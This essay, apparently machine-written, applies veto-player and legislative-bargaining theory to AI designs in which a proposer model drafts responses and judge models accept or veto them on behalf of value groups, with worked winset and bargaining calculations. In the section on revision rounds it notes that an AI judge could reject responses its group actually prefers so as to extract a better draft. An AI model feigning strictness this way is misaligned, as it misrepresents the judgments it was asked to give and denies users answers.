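# Proposers and veto-holding judges in AI alignment: whose values win, and how to design the roles fairly

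## What proposers, judges and vetoes are in an AI system

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to make an AI system serve people whose values differ, instead of fitting it to one average set of values. Some systems that could do this divide the work between a proposer, which decides which response goes forward, and judges, which accept or reject it, each on behalf of some group of people or some value. Legislatures work similarly, with a committee that drafts a bill and other actors who can stop it. Political scientists have long studied how such rules favour some members over others before anyone votes. If the same holds for AI systems, the designer partly decides whose values win by assigning the roles.

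### One request and three judges

About 1,000 people from 19 countries told OpenAI how they wanted a chatbot to answer prompts that touch on contested values. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published the criteria they wrote and rated. One prompt reads "economic advantages of polygyny in rural senegal". One criterion is that the answer should cover only the economics and leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it. Another is that it should point out patriarchal power and the drawbacks for women. A third is that it should give the Islamic context that explains why people there accept the practice.

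In one possible system for answering this prompt, one language model drafts a response and three others read it. Each of the three is instructed to speak for the people behind one of those criteria, and each votes yes or no. If any of them votes no, the user gets a refusal.

The opening draft lists only economic arguments for the practice, such as more hands for farm work. The economics judge accepts it. The religious-context judge's group would have liked more, but it prefers a thin answer to none, so that judge accepts too. The equality judge vetoes the draft because its group prefers no answer to a one-sided one. The user gets a refusal, even though two of the three judges accepted the draft.

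The *proposer* is the drafting model, which chooses one or more responses to submit to the judges. A *judge* is a model or person that accepts or rejects a proposed response. Each judge here has a *veto*, which means it can block a response even if all the others accept it. The *default* is the refusal the user gets when no proposed response passes. A *value group* is the people or value system that a proposer or judge represents.

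A designer can also allow a *revision round*, another chance to propose after a rejection. Suppose the new draft adds a paragraph on what wives gain and lose in income and property, and one sentence on Islamic law. The economics group finds that acceptable because most of it is still economics, and all three judges accept. A different draft, with one line on wives and a full paragraph on Islamic law, might also have passed. Each judge compared the submitted draft with a refusal, not with the other draft, and the proposer chose which of the acceptable drafts to submit.

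Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, observed this division of power in games that used points instead of prose. One language model played three representatives, each instructed to do the best it could for its own group. One representative made the only offer and all three voted on it, so the proposer was also a judge. In one game, the fallback after a failed vote was 41 points for the proposer's group and 42 for each of the others. Speaking for the second group, its representative requested a different outcome, worth 51, 58 and 60. The proposer instead offered one worth 77, 33 and 71, the second representative voted no, and everyone got the fallback. The veto left the second group with nine more points than the offer would have, but it could not get the group the 16 additional points in the plan its representative had asked for, because only the proposer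 could put that plan to a vote.

A veto is also a narrower power than the right to replace a response. A reviewer that can substitute its own answer is really a second proposer, and a risky one. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) tested two small open-weight models on 96 invented policy tasks, each with a known best answer. With either model, when the reviewer's recommendation always took effect, it replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones. All 96 survived under a stricter rule, which allowed a replacement only if the reviewer proved, in a record that a program could check, that the proposal broke a binding constraint and the replacement did not. But this rule also stopped the reviewer from improving proposals that were permissible but second-best, which was a serious drawback on another set of tasks. The default also differs from the one in the Senegal case, because an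 objection that fails the check leaves the original proposal standing.

### Three forms of pluralism, and why one answer forces a choice

*Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model can be pluralistic. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) applies all three to the same question of whether a city should expand car-free streets.

Under Overton pluralism, named after the political term for the range of acceptable opinion, the model presents every reasonable answer. Here that might mean expanding broadly, expanding with exemptions, and keeping access as it is. Under steerable pluralism, the model answers faithfully from a stated perspective, such as one that puts access for people with limited mobility first. Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If half the population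 wants broad expansion, half of the model's answers should favour it.

Each form of pluralism requires someone to make a choice. Overton pluralism requires a boundary around "reasonable" views, and a badly drawn one produces false balance. Steering requires a list of permitted perspectives. Matching a distribution requires choosing a population, and the model then reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are. The model can also match the overall distribution while misrepresenting every group within it. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two figures still matches the overall 50-50 split.

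Steering and distribution-matching soften conflicts by giving different answers to different people or on different occasions, which is impossible with a single response that everybody shares. Under Overton pluralism, a single response can include every view, but that would not satisfy everyone in the Senegal case, where one group wants the other group's material left out. Hitzig and colleagues note that for many prompts no one response could reasonably meet all the criteria. They also made a condensed list for each prompt, with at most four highly rated criteria that are compatible with each other. The list for the Senegal prompt keeps a neutral tone, cited economic advantages, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies, but omits the Islamic context. They write that the condensed lists often reflect the dominant perspectives among the participants.

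OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), an earlier report on the same project, found that participants agreed about 80% of the time with a model that ranked responses by the company's written rules. Disagreements with the model clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The company concedes that some disagreements among participants reveal divides "where no single default will satisfy everyone".

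The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, makes the choice by averaging. It rewards a model for responses that human raters prefer, and so fits it to an average preference. Sorensen and colleagues object that this treats human variation as noise. In experiments with controlled preference data, *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) traces the poor fit for minority groups to the single training objective itself, so later repairs leave the cause in place. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, concludes that nobody can call a system aligned without saying for whom. Even when everyone's preferences are known, somebody has to pick the rule that combines them, a power that *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) calls aggregation-rule authority. An arrangement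 of proposers and judges is one such rule, even if its designers only meant to add a safety check.

### How common designs fill the roles

The same three questions apply to any design: who proposes, who can block, and what happens when nothing passes.

| Design | Who proposes | Who can block | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator with a guard model (a separate model that screens outputs) | The generator | The guard model, alone | Usually a refusal or a stock message |
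| Reviewer that must prove a violation | The first agent, then the reviewer if its proof holds | The reviewer, on the stated grounds only | The original proposal |
| Critics that apply written principles | The model that drafts and rewrites | Nobody outright; criticism leads to a rewrite | The latest rewrite |
| Panel that votes on candidates | Whatever model writes the candidates | No single member | None needed, since some candidate wins |
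| Agents that must reach consensus | Every agent | Any agent that holds out, if the rule is unanimity | Whatever the designer sets for a deadlock |

The row on written principles covers Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own drafts according to a list of rules. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), members of the public shaped the principles on Polis, an online deliberation platform, and the developers then trained a model on them. After that, the public has no further influence, and no group has a judge that could stop the model's answer to a user's request.

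*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) points to Freedman's proposal for a voting panel, in which a system generates diverse candidates, and reward functions that score them differently vote for the winner. A designer can also give a panel vetoes by letting a minority reject a candidate. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had 14 language models check the validity of other models' outputs. Under majority rule, the largest error was 14.8%. When four votes were enough to reject an output, it fell to 2.8%, because the individual checkers were too ready to approve. Those checkers were looking for mistakes, which is different from rejecting an output because they dislike its values.

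Much the same goes for Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, who compared voting, consensus and a single deciding agent. Consensus did better on tasks that need knowledge, the other two on tasks that need logic. (Kaesberg calls the deciding agent a judge, but it picks the winner, where a judge in the sense used here can only accept or reject.)

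Many systems that consult several agents or personas have no veto. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which generated personas comment on a dilemma. A main model then summarises the comments, selects one persona or combines the personas' answer distributions, depending on which form of pluralism the task calls for. If the main model leaves out a persona's view, that persona cannot contest the result. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025), a survey, describes teams of agents that flag each other's questionable suggestions and request corrections. Such a flag amounts to a veto only if it prevents the suggestion from going ahead.

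### Three tests of fairness

A system passes the default test if no value group ends up worse off than under the default, which is what happens when an offer is refused. Ali calls a breach of this test "harmful exclusion". In 12 games with conflicting interests, each played under two message conditions, GPT-4.1 representatives passed 15 of 24 offers by majority rule, and all 15 left some group worse off. Under unanimity they passed two, and both left every group better off. The veto therefore protected the groups, but it left them with the default in the other 22 cases. The test is only as good as the default. If a refusal hurts one group far more than the others, that group will accept almost any offer, and the system will still pass.

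*Influence is in proportion to a group's size.* This test has exact versions for systems that give several answers. Kraiczy and colleagues study a system that collects the views of a few simulated individuals before it writes a response. If there are n people and k places, a group of at least ℓn/k people has a claim to ℓ places. With 1,000 people and ten places, 300 people can claim three, and the more closely they agree, the better the answers they can insist on. For a model that varies its answers at random, *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) divides the probability of a group's favoured response by the group's share of the population, and requires this ratio to be at least α. A group with 20% of the population whose favoured response appears 10% of the time has a ratio of 0.5; perfect proportionality is 1. A single shared response can't be divided this way, but a designer can still divide the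 power to block. The proportional veto core is the set of responses left when each coalition can block a share of the options in proportion to its size.

*The result does not depend on which group was given which role.* This role-swap test is modelled on the anonymity condition in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026), under which the collective judgment stays the same if the members of a group exchange their judgments among themselves. In the Senegal case, the test means letting the religious-context group write the drafts and seeing whether the same text comes out. It probably would not, since that group would put forward the draft with the full paragraph on Islamic law, and the same three judges might well accept it.

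The tests can conflict. Equal vetoes serve the default test if each judge votes as its group would, but they let a group with 5% of the population block a response as surely as one with 60%. Weighting the judges by group size fixes this but fails the role-swap test, because moving a group to a seat with more weight can change the result. Counting people instead of groups eases the conflict between group size and the role-swap test, since a rule can treat every person alike and still give a large group more influence. It doesn't ease the conflict between group size and the default test. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) accept that some stakeholders' preferences may deserve more weight than others', and want the weights to be decided democratically. A system that refuses every request passes two of the tests, because it leaves nobody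 worse off than the default and gives the same result whoever proposes, so the scores mean little without the rate at which the system answers.

### Legislatures, courts and a few experiments

Some of the theory for predicting whose values such a system favours comes from the study of legislatures. Researchers start from the status quo, the law that stays in force if no bill passes. They ask which changes every actor with a veto would accept, called the winset, and what the actor who writes the bill can get within that set. In an AI system, the default corresponds to the status quo. The comparison is imperfect because legislators vote on their own preferences, while a judge model works from instructions about someone else's and can get them wrong.

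The other body of theory began with courts on which several judges decide one case. Legal scholars noticed that majority verdicts on the separate criteria can contradict the majority verdict on the conclusion, even when each judge is consistent. This is called the discursive dilemma. Philosophers and economists generalised the problem into the theory of judgment aggregation. Its theorems hold for any inputs that meet their assumptions, and Dietrich and List mention combining the inputs of several AI agents as one application. Whether language models meet those assumptions is an empirical question.

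Direct tests are recent and few. The closest are Ali's games from November 2026. They used one model at a time in all three roles, with a short list of plans and payoffs fixed in advance. A judge in those games could look up what its group stood to lose, while the equality judge in the Senegal case would have to work that out from a paragraph of prose.

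## Working out which responses every judge would accept

A judge with a veto should accept anything its value group prefers to the default. A designer who knows what each group wants and how much it dislikes the default can therefore work out, before the system answers anyone, which responses could pass. The method comes from the political scientist George Tsebelis, who wanted to compare how easily different governments can change their laws. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) uses *veto player* for anyone whose agreement a change requires, such as a president who can reject bills or a party in a governing coalition.

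### Drawing the map

Tsebelis treats every possible policy as a point on a map. If a legislature has two budgets to set, defence spending is one axis and social security spending is the other. Each veto player has an ideal point, the combination it likes best, and prefers whichever of two policies is closer to that point. The status quo is also a point, though Tsebelis says "default solution" would be the more general term.

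To apply this to an AI system, a designer marks the default and each judge's ideal response, then draws a circle centered on each ideal that passes through the default. Each judge prefers everything inside its circle to the default, so the responses that could pass are those inside all the circles. This overlap is the *winset*. In symbols, a judge with ideal *a* accepts response *x* in place of default *q* when |*x* − *a*| < |*q* − *a*|, and the winset contains every *x* that meets this condition for all the judges.

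Suppose the default is at (0,0), an east judge has its ideal at (1,0) and a north judge has its ideal at (0,1). Each judge alone accepts a disc of radius 1, with an area of π, or about 3.14. The discs overlap in a lens with its tips at (0,0) and (1,1). A line between the tips cuts the lens into two equal pieces. Each piece is a quarter of a disc minus a right-angled triangle, so its area is π/4 − 1/2. The lens therefore has an area of about 0.57, less than a fifth of what either judge would accept alone.

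Adding a west judge, with its ideal at (−1,0), creates a deadlock. Its disc touches the east judge's disc only at (0,0), because any move away from the default takes the response farther from at least one of their ideals. No other response can pass, so every user gets the default. Removing the north judge would not change this, but removing either the east or the west judge would restore a lens of area 0.57.

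The *core* is the set of defaults that no proposal can displace. When every judge has a veto and prefers responses closer to their own ideal, the core is the area that their ideals span, which is the line between two ideals or the triangle between three. From any point in that area, every move leaves at least one judge worse off. The default in the example is in the core because it lies on the bottom edge of the triangle. If it lay below the triangle, all three judges would accept some move upwards.

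The winset doesn't determine which response the user gets. In the models reviewed in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004), the proposer picks the acceptable option it likes best. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) starts from the winset because doing so requires only one assumption about bargaining, that nobody accepts an outcome they like less than the default.

### When an extra judge makes a difference

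Giving another judge a veto never adds responses to the winset, because a response must still pass every earlier test as well as the new one. This is Tsebelis's first proposition, and it holds whatever the judges' preferences are.

An extra judge often changes nothing. If we add a third judge halfway between the east and north judges, at (0.5, 0.5), its disc has only half the area of each of theirs but still contains the whole lens, so the winset's area stays at 0.57. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, proves that in any number of dimensions, adding a veto player leaves the winset unchanged whenever that player's ideal lies within the span of the others' ideals. He calls this the absorption rule.

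If both outer judges prefer a response to the default, the middle judge does too. A line separates the points closer to the response from the points closer to the default. Both outer judges are on the response's side of that line, so everything between them is too, including the middle judge.

Tsebelis's example is France in the 1980s, when President Mitterrand, a Socialist, faced a right-wing majority in parliament. The majority tried to govern by ordinances, which needed the president's signature, and Mitterrand refused to sign. It then had to pass the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. A president from the majority's own camp would have held the same formal power, but it would not have affected what could pass.

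If AI judges behave like this, giving a moderate group its own judge may not give the group any more influence. When the group's ideal lies between those of two other groups with vetoes, its judge will accept any response that both of their judges accept. The groups with the most extreme ideals therefore determine which responses every judge would accept, however small those groups are.

The distance between the judges therefore matters more than their number. The table gives the winset for several sets of judges, all with the default at (0,0).

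| Ideals of the judges with a veto | Area of the winset |
|---|---|
| (1,0) | 3.14 |
| (1,0) and (0.5,0.5) | 1.07 |
| The same two, plus a hundred judges on the line between them | 1.07 |
| (1,0) and (0,1) | 0.57 |
| (1,0), (0,1) and (−1,0) | 0 (only the default remains) |

Moving the second judge from (0.5,0.5) out to (0,1) nearly halves the winset. Adding a hundred judges between the first and second would not have reduced it at all. Tsebelis's second proposition is that moving a judge farther from the other shrinks the winset, provided the judge moves along the same line and the default stays where it is. Otherwise, judges who are farther apart can have a larger winset. Judges at (10,0) and (0,10) are ten times as far apart as judges at (1,0) and (0,1), but their winset is a hundred times larger, because they are so far from the default that they will accept a great deal to get away from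 it.

### The same judges under majority rule

Suppose the east, north and west judges lose their vetoes and any two votes are enough to replace the default. The east and north judges can then replace it with any response in their lens, and the north and west judges can do the same with theirs. The two lenses have a total area of 1.14, whereas no response could replace the default when all three judges had vetoes.

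But no response is now safe from the next vote. Imagine an organiser who puts responses to the vote in pairs, with each winner going on to face a new challenger:

1. The response at (0.9, 0.9) beats the default, with the votes of the east and north judges.
2. The response at (0.9, −0.8) beats that one, with the votes of the east and west judges.
3. The response at (−1.7, 1.7) beats that one, with the votes of the north and west judges.

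The last winner is 1.84 away from the north and west judges' ideals and 3.19 from the east judge's, while the default was 1 from each. All three judges voted honestly every time, yet they all like the last winner less than the default.

*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) proved that this is what to expect when an issue has several dimensions. A chain of majority votes leads from almost any point to almost any other, so whoever orders the votes can reach virtually any outcome, including ones that everybody dislikes. The proof requires preferences that vary continuously, with no two voters' preferences coinciding locally, but it doesn't require circles. Norman Schofield proved a related result, and the two together are known as the McKelvey–Schofield chaos theorem. The exceptions are cases where some option can't be beaten by any other,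 which requires a very unusual arrangement of ideals.

In practice the organiser has less power than this suggests. Feld, Grofman and Miller's *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (1989) points out that to control the outcome, the organiser has to know everyone's preferences, and the voters have to act on tiny differences. The voters must also judge each pair on its merits without looking ahead, as a judge model that sees only two responses at a time seems to do. Even if all this holds, moving the outcome away from the centre of the voters' ideals can take an impractical number of votes.

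The simplest way for a designer to keep majority voting without the chaos is to make the default the opponent in the last vote. The response at (−1.7, 1.7) would then lose unanimously. Feld and colleagues show that the best the organiser can do under this rule is pick a favourite from the responses that a majority prefers to the default.

A designer can also mix the two rules by giving a veto to a panel that votes by majority. Tsebelis bounds what such a panel accepts using the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half of the members' ideals on either side. If the yolk has radius *r* and its centre is a distance *d* from the default, everything the panel would accept lies within *d* + 2*r* of that centre. A single judge whose ideal is at that centre accepts only what lies within *d* of it. The panel's limit is 2*r* larger because a divided panel contains several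 possible majorities, some of which will accept things that the single judge would block.

Tsebelis uses this to explain why the United States Congress rejected President Clinton's ambitious healthcare plan but could pass small changes afterwards. If the House and the Senate had each been one person, the status quo would have been in the core and nothing could have passed. Raising the majority a panel needs takes this flexibility away, and with a high enough threshold the winset can be empty.

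### Who gains from stability

With vetoes, the organiser's chain of votes would have ended at the first step, because the west judge would have blocked it. Vetoes prevent drift towards responses that everyone dislikes, but they also keep the default in cases where most judges want something else.

Tsebelis takes no side on whether this trade-off is good. He writes that people who like the status quo will want many veto players and people who dislike it will want few. His example of a rule change is the European Union, whose member governments had in practice decided by unanimity, so each had a veto. The Single European Act of 1987 introduced decisions by qualified majority, and hundreds of new laws followed within five years.

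Vetoes preserve bad defaults as well as good ones. Tsebelis cites Robert Franzese's research on budget deficits, which found that countries with many veto players tend to keep their deficits at existing levels, whether high or low. Heavily indebted Italy kept running high deficits, and Switzerland low ones.

When an AI system refuses by default, veto power benefits the groups that mind a refusal least. The closer a group's ideal is to the default, the smaller its circle of acceptable responses, and the more it can rule out without losing much itself. In the Senegal case, the equality group has this advantage. The religious-context group minds a refusal more, so its veto rules out very little.

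### The test on labour laws

Tsebelis (1999), in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, tested the theory on laws and decrees about working time and working conditions in fifteen Western European countries from 1981 to 1991. The data came from an International Labour Organization database and an encyclopedia of labour law. The theory predicts that governments whose parties are ideologically far apart will pass fewer significant laws, and they did. The pattern held when Tsebelis allowed for how long each government lasted and how much its ideology differed from its predecessor's.

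The sample was small, with 75 significant laws. Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) also note in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* that when Tsebelis split the governments by type, the effect was statistically significant only for minimal winning cabinets. These are coalitions that would lose their majority if any party left.

Angelova and colleagues then ran a much larger test, with about 5,600 reforms in 13 countries over 20 years. They took the reforms from more than 1,000 reports that country experts had written for businesses and governments. Across all governments, the distance between the most extreme coalition parties had no detectable effect on the number of reforms. But in minimal winning cabinets, the predicted number fell from about 21 a year to about 14 as the distance went from its lowest to its highest value.

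This makes sense if the theory is right about vetoes but Tsebelis was too quick to assume that every governing party has one. In a coalition with votes to spare, the other parties can outvote a small partner. A minority government needs votes from the opposition, so a party outside the government may hold a veto. Likewise, an analysis of an AI system should count only the judges whose rejection stops a response.

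Both studies counted how many laws passed. They support the prediction that distant veto players make change rarer, but they did not check whether the laws that passed were inside the winset.

### From budgets to prose

A designer would have to choose the axes for written responses, because prose doesn't come with them as budgets do. In the Senegal case, one axis could be the number of paragraphs about the position of wives, and the other the number about Islamic law. The economics group's ideal response has no paragraphs on either topic, so it is at (0,0). Suppose the equality group's ideal is at (2,0) and the religious-context group's is at (0,2).

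The refusal has no natural place on this map. It mentions neither wives nor Islamic law, but putting it at (0,0) would treat it as the same as the economics group's favourite answer. The designer would instead have to find out how bad each group considers a refusal and use that to set the radius of the group's circle.

This repair breaks the absorption rule. In the earlier example, the circle of the judge at (0.5,0.5) ran through the default and contained the whole lens. If that judge's group hardly minds a refusal, its circle might have a radius of only 0.3, which would shrink the winset's area from 0.57 to about 0.28. A moderate group that is content with a refusal can therefore block as much as an extreme one.

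Real judges may not go by distance either. The equality judge rejected the draft that covered only economics, which is 2 away from its ideal. If one line counts as a tenth of a paragraph, the draft with one line on wives and a full paragraph on Islamic law is at (0.1, 1), which is 2.15 away, so a judge that went by distance would have to reject it too. The equality group might well accept it, because one line about the drawbacks could be enough to keep the answer from being one-sided. The three criteria in that case all depend on whether a response includes something, and a yes-or-no requirement doesn't produce a circle of acceptable responses.

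Tsebelis admits that circles are a simplification, since a real legislator would also care whether a budget is too high or too low. He says this affects how he presents his argument, not its logic. That is true of the first proposition, which is only about overlap, but the second proposition and the absorption rule depend on distance. A judge with a flat rule against any mention of religion could block a response that two other judges accept, even if its ideal lies exactly between theirs. The chaos theorem holds without circles but needs a continuous range of options, and a short list of drafts may contain no cycle.

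The overlap can be found without a map. In Ali's bargaining games, each plan was a row of payoffs, and comparing the rows with the fallback gives the winset. In the game described earlier, the winset includes the plan that the second representative asked for but not the one that the proposer offered, even though a majority would pass the proposer's plan.

For prose, a designer could have a model write a few hundred varied drafts for one request and ask each judge whether it prefers each draft to the default. The drafts that every judge accepts are a sample of the winset. If a judge accepts every draft that all the others accept, its veto has no effect for this request. The judges may make mistakes, so their groups might not accept the same drafts.

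A small winset also has different effects in a chatbot than in a legislature. In a legislature, policy changes slowly, but any new law becomes the status quo for the next debate. A chatbot returns to the same refusal for each new user, so if acceptable answers are hard to find and the proposer misses them, people who make that kind of request keep getting refused.

The share of drafts that pass depends on the model that writes them. If it writes only cautious drafts, most may pass, and the judges will look easier to satisfy than they are. If it never writes the one compromise that all of them would accept, they will appear deadlocked when they aren't.

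## Measuring what the proposer gains and what a veto is worth

When several responses would pass, the user gets whichever one the proposer submits. A designer can measure what this choice is worth to a value group by comparing what the user gets when that group proposes with what the user gets when another group does. The designer can measure what a veto is worth in the same way, by comparing the results with and without it. Both measurements depend heavily on what happens after a rejection.

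### One offer, take it or leave it

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest budget that local voters will approve. The official proposes a single budget in a referendum. If voters reject it, the school gets an amount that the law fixed in advance.

Suppose the middle voter wants to spend 100 and dislikes overspending as much as underspending. If the legal fallback is 80, this voter will accept anything up to 120, and if it is 40, anything up to 160. At least half the voters want 100 or more, and they will accept at least as much as the middle voter does, so those budgets pass. The proposer therefore gains more when the fallback is worse for voters. Romer and Rosenthal reach the "seemingly perverse" conclusion that most voters may be better off if the official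 can raise some tax without asking them. If the fallback is no tax at all, there will be no school, and voters will approve a very large budget to avoid that.

Cameron and McCarty review the same model with Congress as the proposer and the president holding a veto. If policies are points on a line and the default *q* is below the president's ideal *p*, the president accepts any bill from *q* to 2*p* − *q*, and Congress picks its favourite from that range. If Congress knows the president's ideal, it never sends a bill that the president will veto, so we cannot infer how much power the veto confers from the number of vetoes. Similarly, if a judge in an AI system has never rejected a draft, it may have no influence, or the proposer may be fitting every draft to what the judge will accept.

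### Four groups on a line

Suppose four value groups disagree about how much detail a chatbot should give on a risky practice such as extended fasting. On a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all it can give), their ideals are 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. The default is a refusal, which is 0 on this scale. One group proposes, and each of the others has a judge with a veto.

A judge with ideal *p* accepts anything up to 2*p*, which is 0.6 for the 0.3 group. The other three groups accept anything on the scale, because full detail is no farther from their ideals than a refusal is. The table shows which response the user gets and how far it is from each group's ideal.

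| Who proposes | Response | Distance for the 0.3 group | For the 0.5 group | For the 0.8 group | For the 1.0 group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 group | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 group | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 group | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 group | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Nobody (refusal) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The response at 0.6 leaves the 0.3 group exactly as badly off as a refusal would. (The model assumes that a judge accepts when it is indifferent. If it didn't, the proposer would offer slightly less than 0.6.)

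The 0.3 group gains 0.3 by proposing instead of the 0.8 or 1.0 group. The 1.0 group gains nothing by proposing instead of the 0.8 group, because the same limit constrains both.

The vetoes are even less equal. Without the 0.3 group's veto, the 0.8 and 1.0 groups would each propose their own ideal, leaving the 0.3 group 0.5 or 0.7 away from its ideal instead of 0.3. Its veto is therefore worth 0.2 or 0.4, depending on which of them proposes. Removing any one of the other vetoes would change nothing. This system fails the role-swap test, but the vetoes do narrow the range of possible responses from between 0.3 and 1.0 to between 0.3 and 0.6.

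A proposer that is unsure what the judges will accept must choose between a safe response and a gamble. Suppose the 1.0 group proposes and doesn't know whether the most cautious judge's ideal is 0.3 or 0.45. A response at 0.6 will certainly pass, but it is 0.4 from the proposer's ideal. A response at 0.9 is only 0.1 away, but a judge with an ideal of 0.3 will veto it, and the resulting refusal is 1.0 away. By Cameron and McCarty's formula, the gamble is better for the proposer on average if the probability of the stricter judge is below (0.45 − 0.3)/0.45, or one third. Vetoes do occur in this version of the model, and they become more likely as the proposer's ideal and the judge's expected ideal move apart.

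### What further rounds change

A revision round lets the judges reject a draft and wait for a better one, but it gives them no extra power if the same group always proposes and knows what they want. Cameron and McCarty describe a proof of this by the political scientist David Primo. In the last round, the 1.0 group will offer 0.6, as before. The 0.3 group's judge can foresee this, so it gains nothing by rejecting 0.6 earlier, and the proposer has no reason to offer anything better.

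When the proposer is unsure of the judge's ideal, the judge can gain by pretending to be strict. In one of Cameron and McCarty's examples, the proposer's ideal is 1, the default is 0, and the judge's ideal is either 0.25 or 0.6. The proposer plans to ask for 1 first and to settle for 0.5 if the judge refuses. A judge at 0.6 prefers 1 to the default but likes 0.5 much more, so it does better to reject the first offer if the chance that a rejection ends the bargaining is below 60%. An AI judge told to do its best for its group has the same reason to block a response that the group prefers to a refusal, if the judge knows that another draft will follow.

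Rounds matter more when the proposer can change. *Gaining Power through Enlargement* (Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton, 2009) calls David Baron and John Ferejohn's 1989 model the leading model of legislative bargaining. In it, members divide a fixed sum. A randomly chosen member proposes a division, and if the others vote it down, the next proposer is also chosen at random. A discount factor, δ, accounts for delay. If δ is 0.9, a share that arrives one round later is worth 10% less. The same δ can also represent a 90% chance of another round, with nobody receiving anything if there isn't one.

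Take three members who are equally likely to propose, majority rule and a δ of 0.9. Let *v* be the share each member expects before chance picks the proposer. A member who votes no can expect 0.9*v*, so that is the price of a vote. The proposer buys one vote and keeps the rest. Each member has a one-in-three chance of proposing, a one-in-three chance of selling its vote and a one-in-three chance of getting nothing:

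*v* = ⅓(1 − 0.9*v*) + ⅓(0.9*v*) + ⅓(0) = ⅓

Each member's expected share is a third, but the actual division will be 0.7 for the proposer, 0.3 for its partner and 0 for the member left out.

Now give one member a veto, so that a division needs its vote and one other. Let *V* be its expected share and *W* the expected share of each of the others. When one of the others proposes, it has to pay the veto holder 0.9*V*. When the veto holder proposes, it needs only one of the other two, picks either with equal probability and pays 0.9*W*:

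*V* = ⅓(1 − 0.9*W*) + ⅔(0.9*V*)

*W* = ⅓(1 − 0.9*V*) + ⅙(0.9*W*)

The three shares add up to 1, so *W* is (1 − *V*)/2. Substituting this into the first equation gives *V* = 11/15, or about 0.73, and *W* = 2/15, or about 0.13. The veto more than doubles its holder's expected share. The veto holder can hold out for a larger share because no deal can go ahead without it, while each of the others risks being left out of the next deal.

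For any discount factor δ, the same steps give *V* = (2 − δ)/(6 − 5δ). This rises from a third when a delay destroys everything (δ = 0) towards the whole sum as the loss from delay disappears (δ approaches 1). Winter (1996) proved in *Voting and Vetoing* that, in general, members without a veto end up with nothing when delay causes almost no loss.

In a single final offer, the same veto is worth far less, because it only guarantees its holder what it would get if the offer failed. If everyone would get nothing, the proposer can take the whole sum, and the veto holder expects a third, like everybody else. If the veto holder would get 0.2, another member who proposes has to offer it 0.2. If it had no veto, that proposer could give it nothing and buy the third member's vote instead.

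| Rule, with δ = 0.9 | Expected share before chance picks a proposer | What the proposer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, no vetoes | 0.33 each | 0.70 |
| Majority that must include one veto holder | 0.73 for the veto holder, 0.13 for each of the others | 0.88 if it is the veto holder, 0.34 if not |
| Unanimity | 0.33 each | 0.40 |
| Single final offer, one veto holder, default worth nothing | 0.33 each | 1.00 |

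Drouvelis and colleagues calculated how a veto holder's expected share grows with the number of bargaining rounds. Three members, one with a veto, divide 120 points. There is no penalty for delay, but everyone gets nothing if the last round fails. With one round, each member expects 40 points. With two, the veto holder expects 53 and the others 33 each, and with 20, theveto holder expects 118 and the others 1 each. Applying their method to five rounds gives 82 for the veto holder and 19 for each of the others. A deadline, one of the remedies Winter studied, therefore limits what a single veto holder can extract. For a designer, the equivalent is a cap on revision rounds.

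All these figures assume that the veto holder sometimes proposes. If it never does, its first equation becomes *V* = 0.9*V*, whose only solution is 0. *Proposal rights, veto rights, and political bargaining* (McCarty 2000) studies how the two rights interact. According to graduate students' notes on that article (Wikisum, *McCarty*), a veto helps only those patient enough to use it, and vetoes stop mattering when the distribution of proposal rights is extreme.

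Many AI judges can only accept or reject a proposal. If these models apply, such a judge can expect no more than its group would get by default, however many revision rounds the designer allows, unless the proposer is unsure what the judge will accept.

### What people do with these powers

People with a veto do better than people without one, though by much less than the theory predicts. Drouvelis and colleagues had students at the University of Nottingham play the 20-round game ten times, with changing partners and roles. The veto holders averaged about 70 points and the others about 25, while the theory predicts 118 and 1. The gap widened with practice. In the last four games the averages were 79 and 21, and by then veto holders rejected every offer of 40 points, an equal share.

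Sung (2007), in *Dissertation abstract*, describes experiments in which the sum shrank by either 5% or 50% after each rejection. With a 5% loss, the formula above implies that a veto holder gets 92% when it proposes and 80% when it doesn't. Drouvelis and colleagues cite an experiment by John Kagel and others with the same predictions, but veto holders got only 62% and 52% respectively, even in deals that excluded the third member. *Veto power in committees* reports that a veto slowed decisions and greatly increased the proposer's power, and that members without a veto were much more willing to compromise.

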